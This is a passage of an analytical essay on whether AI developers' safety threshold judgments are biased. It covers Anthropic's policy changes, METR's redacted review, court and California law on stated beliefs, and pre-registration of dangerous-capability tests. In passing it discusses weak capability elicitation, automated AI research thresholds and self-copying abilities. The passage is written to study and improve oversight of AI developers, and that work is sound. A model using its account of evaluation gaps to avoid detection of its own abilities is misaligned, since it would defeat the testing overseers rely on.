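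Surprise can also explain why a team rechecks a bad result, which is a bigger problem for the critics. Kunda describes an experiment in which people examined an implausible claim, that caffeine might be good for them, about as critically as a threatening one. A team whose earlier models all scored around 50 has good reason to recheck a 62, whatever it hopes to find. Extra scrutiny of a bad result is therefore poor evidence of bias unless the team would have accepted an equally surprising good result without it. If the next model unexpectedly scored 38, a team that was merely surprised would check that result just as hard.

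Defenders can reply that developers now publish long reports, and that people reason better when they have to explain themselves. Several experiments partly support this. People who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to do so. Announcing a review after the results are in therefore does little to improve a developer's judgment. The participants in those studies also had no stake in the answer. People who do have a stake can study the evidence more closely and remain partisan, as supporters and opponents of a higher drinking age did in one study, so a biased process can still produce a thorough report.

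Having to justify a judgment can even make it worse. In one experiment, people who expected to explain their predictions gave relevant information less weight when it was mixed with irrelevant information. A framework that calls for a holistic view of all the evidence may invite this mistake, because one alarming result can get too little weight among many uninformative ones. Telling people to be unbiased doesn't help much either. When experimenters tried it, people were just as hard on research they disliked. The bias disappeared when experimenters asked them what they would have thought of the same study if it had had the opposite result.

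Critics could usefully ask themselves that question too. A watchdog attracts attention and donations by finding violations, and someone who has argued for years that companies can't regulate themselves will not want to find that one did. Kahan remarks that people who see motivated reasoning only in their opponents may be engaging in it themselves. Critics have far less money at stake than developers, but Kunda's mechanism also applies when reputations and convictions are at stake.

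Even if the bias is real and common, outsiders can infer fairly little from it about any one announcement. Suppose they think a model's true pass rate is equally likely to be 55% or 63%, and the developer reports a score below the 60% threshold. If the developer ran the test once, there is about a 22% chance that the true rate is above the threshold. If the developer reruns the test once after an unwelcome result, the chance is about 30%. Outsiders who suspect this habit should trust every favourable result near the threshold somewhat less, but they would be wrong to assume that any particular one is false, since about seven in ten would still be correct.

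## The view that motive cannot be read from outside

Some observers accept that bias is common but think outsiders usually can't tell whether it affected a particular judgment. An honest developer and a motivated one can look at the same data and publish the same statement. On this view, outsiders should stop guessing at motives and examine how the developer reached its judgment, or press for rules that leave the developer less to judge.

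### A late change to a policy

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement in ASL-3, its set of protections for models that might substantially help amateurs make biological and similar weapons. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop thefts of model weights by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". About eight days later, the company announced ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

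The next day the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a forum thread he had started the year before, objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He thought the exempted group might include a large share of the technical staff. He also wondered why Anthropic would have weakened the standard if its security already met it, and suspected that the company had been breaking its own policy until the change. But he listed innocent explanations too, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. He wrote that outsiders had to "trust Anthropic quite a bit" to rule out a breach.

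Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, replied on May 26 that he wasn't sure he agreed. He wrote that a company that understands a risk well in advance shouldn't lower the bar at the last minute, but one that doesn't may learn more as the decision approaches and may rationally conclude that a lower bar is enough. He accepted that biased judgment would produce the same pattern. He called the difficulty of telling the two apart from outside "a major reason to potentially prefer regimes other than 'voluntary safety policy'". He also thought that critics shouldn't act as though a stricter regime were already in force, partly because this might delay one. Until then, he valued the policies mainly for showing how each company was weighing the trade-offs.

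Greenblatt answered that policies exist in large part so that people can comment on them in advance, which a late change prevents. He proposed a norm that people should by default consider it somewhat bad to substantially weaken a policy just as it comes into use, especially if the company gives no satisfactory explanation. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies commit to a public comment period before changing a policy.

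They never settled whether Anthropic had acted in good faith, but a comment period would be useful either way. It would only briefly delay an honest company, and it would stop a biased one from rewriting a rule before anyone could object.

### When the same evidence fits both explanations

Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same evidence. In the earlier example, two teams each reported 57 passes, one after a single count and the other after striking five from a first count of 62. These two explanations for the figure are observationally equivalent to anyone who sees only the announcement.

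More access doesn't always solve the problem. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If well-informed reviewers can be this unsure, a developer's more favourable reading of the same evidence doesn't by itself show bad faith.

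The redactions could also be read in two ways. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A company sincerely worried about this would have redacted the material, but so would a company that wanted to hide how close its models were to a threshold. METR's freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion is slightly better evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted to hide its risks would have had more reason to refuse that freedom.

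An honest judgment and a motivated one probably seldom leave identical evidence. The team that struck out five passes has two sets of marks in its files, while the team that counted once has only one. Outsiders need a way to decide how much such a difference should change their minds.

### How much a marker should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, provides one. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the odds that a process was honest as opposed to motivated:

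posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of marker 1 × likelihood ratio of marker 2 × …

The prior odds are an outsider's odds before looking at the markers, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. Each likelihood ratio works as it did for the companies' pauses, but compares honest processes with motivated ones.

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of honest developers record their criteria with a date before testing, and 40% of motivated ones do, which gives this marker a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that 60% of honest developers keep a record of dissent, against 20% of motivated ones, for a ratio of 3. An outsider who starts with even odds and sees both markers should multiply those odds by 2 and by 3, which gives 6 to 1, or about an 86% chance that the process was honest.

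People can agree about every marker and still disagree about whether the company is honest, because they start from different odds. If the markers multiply the odds of honesty by six, someone who shares Karnofsky's confidence might start at 4 to 1 in favour of honesty and would finish at 24 to 1, or 96%. A critic who starts at 1 to 4 would finish at 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the markers are independent within each group, meaning that an honest developer with dated criteria is no more likely than other honest developers to keep a dissent record, and likewise for motivated developers. In practice, a company that hires one good compliance officer may acquire both. In the extreme case, every developer with a dissent record also has dated criteria, so seeing the two together is no more informative than seeing the dissent record alone. The odds are then 3 to 1,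 or 75%. Weaker overlap would usually leave them somewhere between 3 and 6. (If the markers went together only among honest developers, the odds would rise above 6, but there is little reason to expect that.)

Some markers don't help distinguish honest judgments from motivated ones. Nearly every developer says it takes safety seriously, whatever its motives. If 99% of honest developers and 99% of motivated ones say so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the statement doesn't change the odds that a developer is honest. Sincerity is almost as uninformative when the alternative to honest judgment is motivated reasoning. An employee who speaks with obvious conviction is probably not lying, but she may still have double-checked only the results she disliked.

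Nobody has a set of threshold judgments with known motives from which to measure these ratios, so any numerical answer will be rough. The method is still useful because it makes people estimate how often a motivated developer would have done the same thing, a step that critics and defenders both tend to skip. Greenblatt's suspicion about the late policy change implies that honest companies would rarely make one, while Cotton-Barratt's reply implies that they would do so fairly often.

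### What happens once a marker earns credit

A marker can also lose its value. Suppose investors, journalists and regulators begin to reward developers for publishing dated criteria. If this is easy to do, almost everyone will do it. The share might rise from 80% to 95% among honest developers and from 40% to 90% among motivated ones, again with invented numbers. The ratio of the two shares then falls from 2 to about 1.06, and the marker is no longer much evidence of honesty.

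This can happen without cynicism. A developer may copy a rival's practice because it looks responsible, and its staff may then apply the procedure with the same bias as before. The absence of the marker would still be informative in this example, since 10% of motivated developers lack it compared with 5% of honest ones. But outsiders could seldom use this, because few developers would lack the marker.

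A marker remains more informative if adopting it disadvantages a motivated developer more than an honest one. For example, a developer could give its cut-off and marking rules to an outside body before testing and let that body mark the answers. An honest developer gives up little because it intended to accept the result anyway, while a motivated one loses the chance to re-mark a 62 as a 57. But a motivated developer could still keep most of its freedom by choosing an undemanding test or a cut-off too high for any current model to reach. Outsiders therefore have to judge how much a procedure could have constrained the result, because its presence on a list of good practices is weak evidence.

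### How a court judges a stated belief

Courts have long had to deal with companies that state their views as beliefs. The leading U.S. case on such statements in share offerings is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, said it believed its contracts complied with the law in the registration statement that U.S. law requires before a public offering. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued, arguing that the statement of belief had been false or misleading.

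Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, said that an opinion does not become a false statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that she might be mistaken, but she also asserts as fact that she thinks so. If she doesn't think so, her statement is false. An opinion may also contain a factual claim, as when a chief executive believes her televisions are the sharpest available "because we use a patented technology". If the company has no such patent, that part is false whatever she believes.

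The pension funds did not dispute Omnicare's sincerity, so they couldn't win under this test. The Court then set out another test, based on what the company had left out. A reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will probably assume that it consulted a lawyer. The statement can mislead them if the company never did, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. The investor doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

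The Court limited this test so that a company need not disclose every contrary fact. Kagan gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues approve it. The company could omit his doubts without misleading anyone, even if he later proved to be right. Courts must also read the opinion together with any warnings around it, and investors who sue must identify particular facts that the company omitted about the basis for its opinion. A company can protect itself by disclosing that basis or by making clear how tentative its belief is. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test, including to an allegation that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract.

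Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the sincerity test but thought the Court had gone too far on omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert expect her to have done as much investigation as she considers adequate. The expert and the listener may honestly disagree about how much that is, and he did not want companies to be liable for falling short of the listener's standard. He also feared that investors would use the new test to attack any opinion that turned out badly.

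Scalia's objection is especially strong for AI testing. Lawyers broadly agree on what it means to take legal advice, but nobody has settled how hard a developer must try to draw out a model's abilities before claiming that the model lacks them. The majority told courts to consider the customs of the relevant industry, but in AI those customs are new and the developers themselves are creating them.

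### California's rule for AI developers

The Omnicare decision concerned registration statements, so it applies to an ordinary release announcement only by analogy, although Anthropic's share sale has brought the company's own filings under the same law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, enacted by Senate Bill 53, forbids AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are complying with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

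The exception requires both conditions, so a developer would lose it by sincerely believing something unreasonable or by publishing a reasonable-sounding claim in bad faith. According to a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, legislators added the exception by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier wording would have given less protection to an honest developer whose careful judgment turned out to be false.

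Enforcement is the weaker part of the rule. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law took effect on January 1, 2026, that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and that private parties can't sue over noncompliance. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation would cost even the smallest large developer less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

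Penalties for false statements may also encourage companies to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought the penalty worthwhile provided developers must say sufficiently detailed things about catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar worry in Omnicare's case because companies that want to sell shares have a strong incentive to keep talking. A developer has much less to gain from discussing how its model might help a terrorist. California deals with this partly by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results whenever they release a new frontier model.

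### "We do not believe the threshold is crossed"

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence after reporting a score of 57 against a cut-off of 60. If its staff know that the true count was 62, they don't hold the belief, and the sentence fails the Supreme Court's first test. California's exception wouldn't protect them either, since they acted in bad faith. If they counted once, carefully, and the model scored low by chance, the sentence would pass the first test and should qualify for the exception.

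Now suppose they rechecked only the 62 passes and came to believe in the 57. They are sincere, so the first test can't catch them. But a reader would probably assume they had marked passes and failures by the same standard. By not disclosing that they rechecked only the passes, they may have misled that reader about the basis for their opinion. The same would be true of a team that had no stake in the result and left this out through carelessness, so the test for misleading omissions doesn't depend on anyone's motive.

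California's rule could well lead to the same conclusion, though less surely. The staff acted in good faith in the ordinary sense, so the dispute would be about whether their statement was reasonable. They could argue that 62 was a surprising score and that any careful team would have rechecked it. The attorney general could answer that a careful team would have rechecked the failures too. The section doesn't define "good faith" or "reasonable", which leaves a court considerable discretion in close cases.

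How much other omissions mattered would depend on who knew what. On the Supreme Court's reasoning, the developer could probably leave out one junior tester's doubts if six senior colleagues disagreed with him. It would be harder to justify leaving out that its own biology experts had concluded the model was over the threshold, or that nobody had tested a version with the refusals removed.

The wording can also mislead. A developer that has no idea either way can truthfully say "We do not believe the threshold is crossed". Most readers will take this to mean "we believe the threshold is not crossed", which is a stronger claim and needs evidence that the model lacks the ability. A developer with inconclusive tests could avoid the problem by adding that it could not rule the ability out. Similarly, the developer in the example could publish both counts and explain the recheck, so that readers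 could decide whether to trust the 57.

None of this helps if the developer never discloses the first count. California allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can ask for that text, but the requirement to keep it doesn't cover marking sheets that were never part of a published document. In those cases the attorney general would probably depend on an employee coming forward, and the law protects covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risk.

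### How far rules can replace judgment

Many supporters of safety frameworks never expected them to be sufficient. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that voluntary action by companies "isn't enough" and that regulation is the realistic response if the risk is large. It defends company policies as a way to make regulation easier, because they show lawmakers what companies already do.

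California has gone only part of the way, because developers there still set their own thresholds. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would force a company to explain a change like Anthropic's in May 2025, but the public might see the explanation only after the change took effect. Cotton-Barratt's comment period would come before the change. Laws that require outside audits go further in a different way, by giving someone other than the developer access to the evidence.

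A regulator could instead set the test and the cut-off itself. The developer could then no longer choose them, but the regulator would have to rely on the same immature science and might find it harder to correct a mistake. Someone would also still have to judge whether each of the 62 passes was good, although the rules could give that job to people with less at stake in the answer.

### Why motive still matters

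Critics of this view reply that motives predict what a developer will do next. In the earlier example, repeating the test once after an unwelcome result raised the chance of wrongly clearing the model from about 23% to about 41%. Suppose honest developers run the test only once and motivated developers allow themselves the repeat. An outsider who puts the odds of honesty at 6 to 1 should then see about a 26% chance that the developer will wrongly clear the next such model. At odds of 1 to 6, the chance is about 38%.

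The difference is real, but a rule allowing only one run would bring the figure down to 23% for both kinds of developer. It would work as well as knowing for certain that the developer was honest, and be much easier to achieve. When a rule can settle a choice in advance, outsiders gain little by arguing about motive.

However, rules cover only the choices that somebody foresaw. Staff also decide which dangers to investigate, how long to keep trying when a model fails a task, and whether an odd result deserves a follow-up. Outsiders can't check most of these decisions, so they have to rely on the people making them. This is why Greenblatt regarded the need to trust Anthropic as a problem in itself, and wanted more outside visibility and auditing before anyone relied on such policies for protection. The same issue arises with the METR redactions. Readers who think well of Anthropic can accept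 McCandlish's explanation, but others will want an independent body to inspect what he withheld.

The right response to an error also depends on motive. An honest mistake calls for a better test, while a biased judgment calls for a different decision-maker. If the staff lied, the company should probably remove them, and a regulator may want to impose a penalty. Treating all three cases alike would punish honest people and let dishonest ones off with only a new procedure.

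Motive is also easier to infer from a series of judgments than from one. In another invented example, a developer makes five independent close calls and all five favour release. If an honest developer's close calls went each way half the time, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. A developer whose calls favoured release four times in five would produce the same run about 33% of the time, or roughly ten times as often. But an honest developer could produce it just as easily if its models were all slightly below the threshold, or if it kept using the same flawed test. To rule out those explanations, outsiders would need to learn later what the models could do.

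## Were the criteria fixed before the results were known?

In the earlier example, the staff turned 62 passes into 57 by rechecking the passes and leaving the failures alone. If they had agreed before the test to recheck either every answer or none, rechecking only the passes would have broken their own rule. Pre-registration means recording such criteria and the planned analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the results.

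Fixing the criteria in advance limits motivated reasoning. Someone who chooses her methods before seeing any data may be just as biased towards a particular conclusion, but she can't yet tell which test, cut-off or analysis will lead to it.

Suppose a developer runs three tests, each with 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60, and the model scores 64, 61 and 52. The model has crossed the threshold if only one score, or a majority of them, must reach 60. It has not crossed if all three scores must reach 60, or if the developer uses the average, which is 59. Staff could defend any of these rules in good faith.

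The rules differ greatly in how often they let a dangerous model through. If the true pass rate is 63% on each test and the tests are independent, the developer would wrongly clear the model about 1% of the time when one high score is enough to flag it, 14% when two are needed, and 55% when all three are needed. But the strictest rule, which needs only one high score, would also wrongly flag a model with a true rate of 57%, below the cut-off, about two times in three. No rule is best for every purpose, so a developer that chooses one after seeing the scores can always find a reason to pick the one that suits it.

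### What the developer would have to write down

A pre-registered threshold judgment would need six entries:

- **The test set.** Which tasks the model will face, how many there are, and who has seen them.
- **The effort to draw out the ability.** Which version of the model the testers will use, with what tools, how many attempts at each task, and how much expert time.
- **The cut-off**, with an argument connecting that score to the real danger.
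- **The rule for combining tests**, including what happens when they disagree.
- **The default.** Which results count as unclear, and what the developer will conclude from them.
- **A log of deviations.** Every departure from the plan, with its date and the reason for it.

Developers can easily neglect to specify how hard testers will try to get the model to perform well. A developer that fixes only the test and the cut-off can still get a low score by making little effort, without altering any results. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024, it reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

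According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic replaced specifics, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers. The new standard is closer to the real danger but harder to check, because an auditor can establish whether testers used 1% of the computing power, but auditors could disagree about what a determined attacker would do.

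Even if staff write the plan before the official test, they may already have months of informal evidence. Researchers planning a drug trial usually have no results from it yet, but an AI developer can test unfinished versions of a model during training and knows how the previous model scored. The plan should therefore predate the first test of any version of the model, or at least disclose what staff had already seen.

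Publishing a set of questions about biological weapons would be unsafe and would let future models train on the answers. A developer could instead leave a dated copy with an outside body, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone later changed a word. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, under an earlier policy, kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Such a list could serve as a registration if the recipients had it before testing began.

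### Evidence from hiring and medicine

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied shifting criteria in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one experiment, participants assessed applicants for police chief. The researchers varied the applicant's sex and whether the applicant was streetwise or well educated. Participants changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whichever credentials a male applicant had, rather than claiming that the men were better qualified. When other participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

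A threshold judgment offers the same opportunity. Suppose a model troubleshoots laboratory work well but plans poorly. Staff who want to release it could describe both abilities accurately and then decide that planning mattered more. The experiment suggests that committing to criteria earlier would prevent this, although the decisions were hypothetical and the participants had no money at stake. The participants also didn't know whom they were about to assess, while a developer always knows that the model is its own.

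Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the U.S. National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where they must declare which outcomes they will measure, but had registered none of the earlier trials before publication.

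Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have claimed a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a main outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival treatment, since 64% used a placebo, against 60% before. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25, which should have made success more likely. However, ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation, because registration began for all the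 trials at the same time and its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The twelve trials that found a benefit on another outcome are more useful evidence for threshold judgments, because they show how often researchers would have had a choice among outcomes.

Registration doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep to the plan. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that published outcomes differed from registered ones in about three in ten of the adequately registered trials. Where they could determine the effect of a change, it usually favoured a statistically significant result. They could not have made this comparison without the registrations. An AI developer that registered its criteria might still depart from them, but outsiders could then compare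 those criteria with the release announcement.

A developer testing an AI for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing, and careless work makes that result more likely. In most drug trials, the company hopes to find an effect, which careless work can hide. Registering the outcome alone would therefore help AI testing less than it may have helped medicine.

### The numbers in Anthropic's research threshold

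Anthropic's current policy is far from full pre-registration. It does not specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it gives no test or cut-off score for its biological thresholds. The company's Risk Reports describe the tests and their results together, after testing.

The threshold for automated research is more definite. It covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now tests only for AI research. It will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

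Under the first, its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to automated AI research. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, rather than to causes such as more staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

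Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of baseline progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect is a ninefold gain, so doubled progress would mean roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the effort may yield less than twice the progress.

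Almost every part of the definition still requires judgment:

| Term | What Anthropic has fixed | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fully substitute | All research scientists and engineers, not just some | Whether models could do work that people still share with them |
| Competitive costs | Within a factor of five | Which costs to include |
| Observe or expect | Either is sufficient | How far ahead to look, and how confident to be |
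| Double the rate | Two baseline years of progress in one | What to conclude if the margin of error includes two |
| Overall capabilities | Progress in AI, not in staff productivity | Which index or benchmarks to use |
| The expected rate | Progress must be double this rate too | How fast AI would have advanced without significant help from AI |
| The fastest extended rate | At least three model generations | What counts as a generation |
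| Significant AI contributions | The baseline must exclude them | When they became significant |
| Plausibly and substantially attributable | Automation, as opposed to staff or computing power | How plausible, and how large a share |
| Greater acceleration | It must seem likely if the trend continues | What the trend will do |

One of these decisions can change the result. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year over three early model generations, by 10 points a year over the next three, and is now rising by 18. The expected rate without AI's help is 8. Progress is now 1.8 times as fast as in the fastest earlier period, so the threshold isn't met. But if staff decide that AI was already contributing significantly during the second period, they have to exclude that period. The ratio is then 2.25, and the same data meet this part of the threshold.

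Real estimates also fall close to the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The policy doesn't specify which index to use or whether 1.9 with that much uncertainty should count as a doubling.

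According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings alongside the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a November 10 filing, but based this on the models it expected, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration therefore relied heavily on the policy's words "or expect". They allow the company to act before the evidence is complete, which is useful for a danger that could grow quickly, but they also make whether the threshold is met depend on a private forecast.

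The definition has been public since July 8, 2026, so outsiders can check a later judgment against it. That is an advantage over a standard published alongside the result. But July 8 was only a week before the date of the models in METR's later review, and Anthropic could presumably already see how quickly its systems were improving. The threshold includes numbers but still falls short of an operational criterion, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

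### OpenAI, xAI and the European code

OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds before testing, but they don't bind the leaders who make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute found that version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't clearly tie its definitions of High and Critical to particular tests or numerical limits. It reached the same conclusion about the version of Anthropic's policy then in force. In both cases it made a partial exception for the highest threshold for automated AI research, which had a more quantitative definition.

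Pre-registration could still work with OpenAI's approach. The company could publish its indicative scores before each release and afterwards explain any final finding that differed from what those scores indicated. Its leaders would keep their discretion, and outsiders would learn how often they used it to clear a model.

Google DeepMind has a comparable threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond historical rates. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is easier to check than "substantially", even though it leaves choices open.

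xAI shows the opposite problem. It set its biological and chemical limit at fewer than one answer in 20 restricted questions, using a test it developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Two people could easily agree on whether a model had exceeded that limit. But the Future of Life Institute points out that xAI hasn't tied the number to any threat scenario, and the number measures how often the model answers, not how much its answers would help an attacker. A company can fix a criterion in advance and apply it faithfully without learning much about the danger.

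The European Union's code of practice falls between these approaches. Measure 4.1, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, requires developers that sign the code to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable", and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement is a modest form of pre-registration, because the developer has to describe that tier before its model reaches it. But a tier can be measurable in principle without a specified test, and the wording doesn't require the developer to choose the test before seeing the results.

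Anthropic once made a stronger promise, to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups and that the rule would add needless complexity. This is a reasonable explanation for a scheme in which one level covers several dangers, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't write the next test for each danger separately.

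### When a fixed test goes out of date

Anthropic made its main argument against fixed tests in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It wrote that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious for the danger they represented. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve each one in advance was impractical.

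This objection is serious because a developer that had promised to rely on a now-saturated test would learn nothing from the score. A new model might also combine abilities in a way that nobody had thought to test. In an affirmative case, the developer can address such surprises and must argue for safety instead of merely reporting a number. But the developer then has to decide how much argument is enough, usually after it has seen the model.

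A developer that has pre-registered a test can still replace it if the test turns out to be bad, as long as the developer records the date, the reason and what it knew at the time. Where possible, it should run both the old and new tests on the same model. Readers can then see whether the change decided the outcome, for example because the model crossed the risk threshold on the old test but not on the new one, and judge the reason for themselves.

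Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy with a different test of whether models could act autonomously. In its first-year review, it disclosed that the policy might have required a formal amendment first, and argued that the new test was a better measure of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Disclosing this was more candid than staying silent, and the argument may well be right. But the disclosure came after the change, when nobody outside the company could influence the choice. A dated entry made at the time of the change would have been better evidence, particularly if it included results from both sets of tasks.

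Deviations can still become a loophole if a company allows itself enough of them. One remedy is to delay any change that makes a test easier to pass until the next model, unless an outside body agrees to it sooner, and to immediately apply any change that reveals more danger. The drawback is that a developer might have to treat a harmless model as dangerous for several months because of a test it already knows is faulty. That could be expensive when releases are only months apart, and an honest company would sometimes bear the expense without making anything safer.

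## Is the same test applied from one release to the next?

A developer can fix its criteria before every test and still bias the results by choosing different criteria each time. Suppose it registers a cut-off of 60 for one model, which scores 52, and a cut-off of 70 for the next, which scores 64. It has followed its plan both times, and only someone who compares the two plans will notice that the second model would have crossed the first model's cut-off.

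A developer is consistent if it treats similar evidence similarly from one release to the next, announces and explains any change of standard, and doesn't time the change to rescue a model that is about to fail. It can still replace a saturated test, provided the new cut-off represents about the same level of danger as the old one. Running the new test on the previous model helps check this. If that model only just passed the old test but passes the new one comfortably, the standard has probably loosened.

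### Turning the reason around

When a developer gives a reason for loosening a test, outsiders can apply the reversal test by asking whether the developer would have accepted the same reason for tightening one. This adapts a question from one of the experiments on motivated reasoning, where people judged research without bias after they imagined it had reached the opposite result.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives several reasons for policy changes, and the test can be applied to them. In October 2024, the company dropped a required sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is probably true, but uncertainty about the right size is at least as good a reason to widen the buffer as to drop it.

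Anthropic applied another reason from the same update, matching thresholds to real dangers, more consistently. It decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, at the level it had first described, did not call for stronger safeguards, but that the ability to speed up AI development did. Anthropic therefore loosened one rule and tightened another for the same reason.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) contains a clause about rivals that fares worse on this test. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would raise the risk to everyone, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. By the same logic, OpenAI's safeguards would matter more if its rivals became more careful, but the clause contains no promise to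 raise them. But to lower its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's policy covers the reverse case. If a competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

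OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in April 2025 gives a mixed result. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. One of OpenAI's reasons was that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, but so do pandemics and cyberattacks, and OpenAI kept thresholds for both. Its other reason was that persuasion didn't meet its general criteria for severe harm. OpenAI applied this reason more consistently, since it used the same criteria to give AI self-improvement a category of its own.

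The test is limited because outsiders have to guess what a company would have done. A company may also reasonably demand better reasons for loosening a rule than for tightening it, since a mistaken loosening could do far more harm. A difference in standards is therefore a concern only when the company accepted weaker reasons for loosening.

### Sixteen changes

The table below lists material changes to three developers' frameworks. A change counts as loosening if it made stronger safeguards less likely or less demanding. ASL-3 is the set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4.

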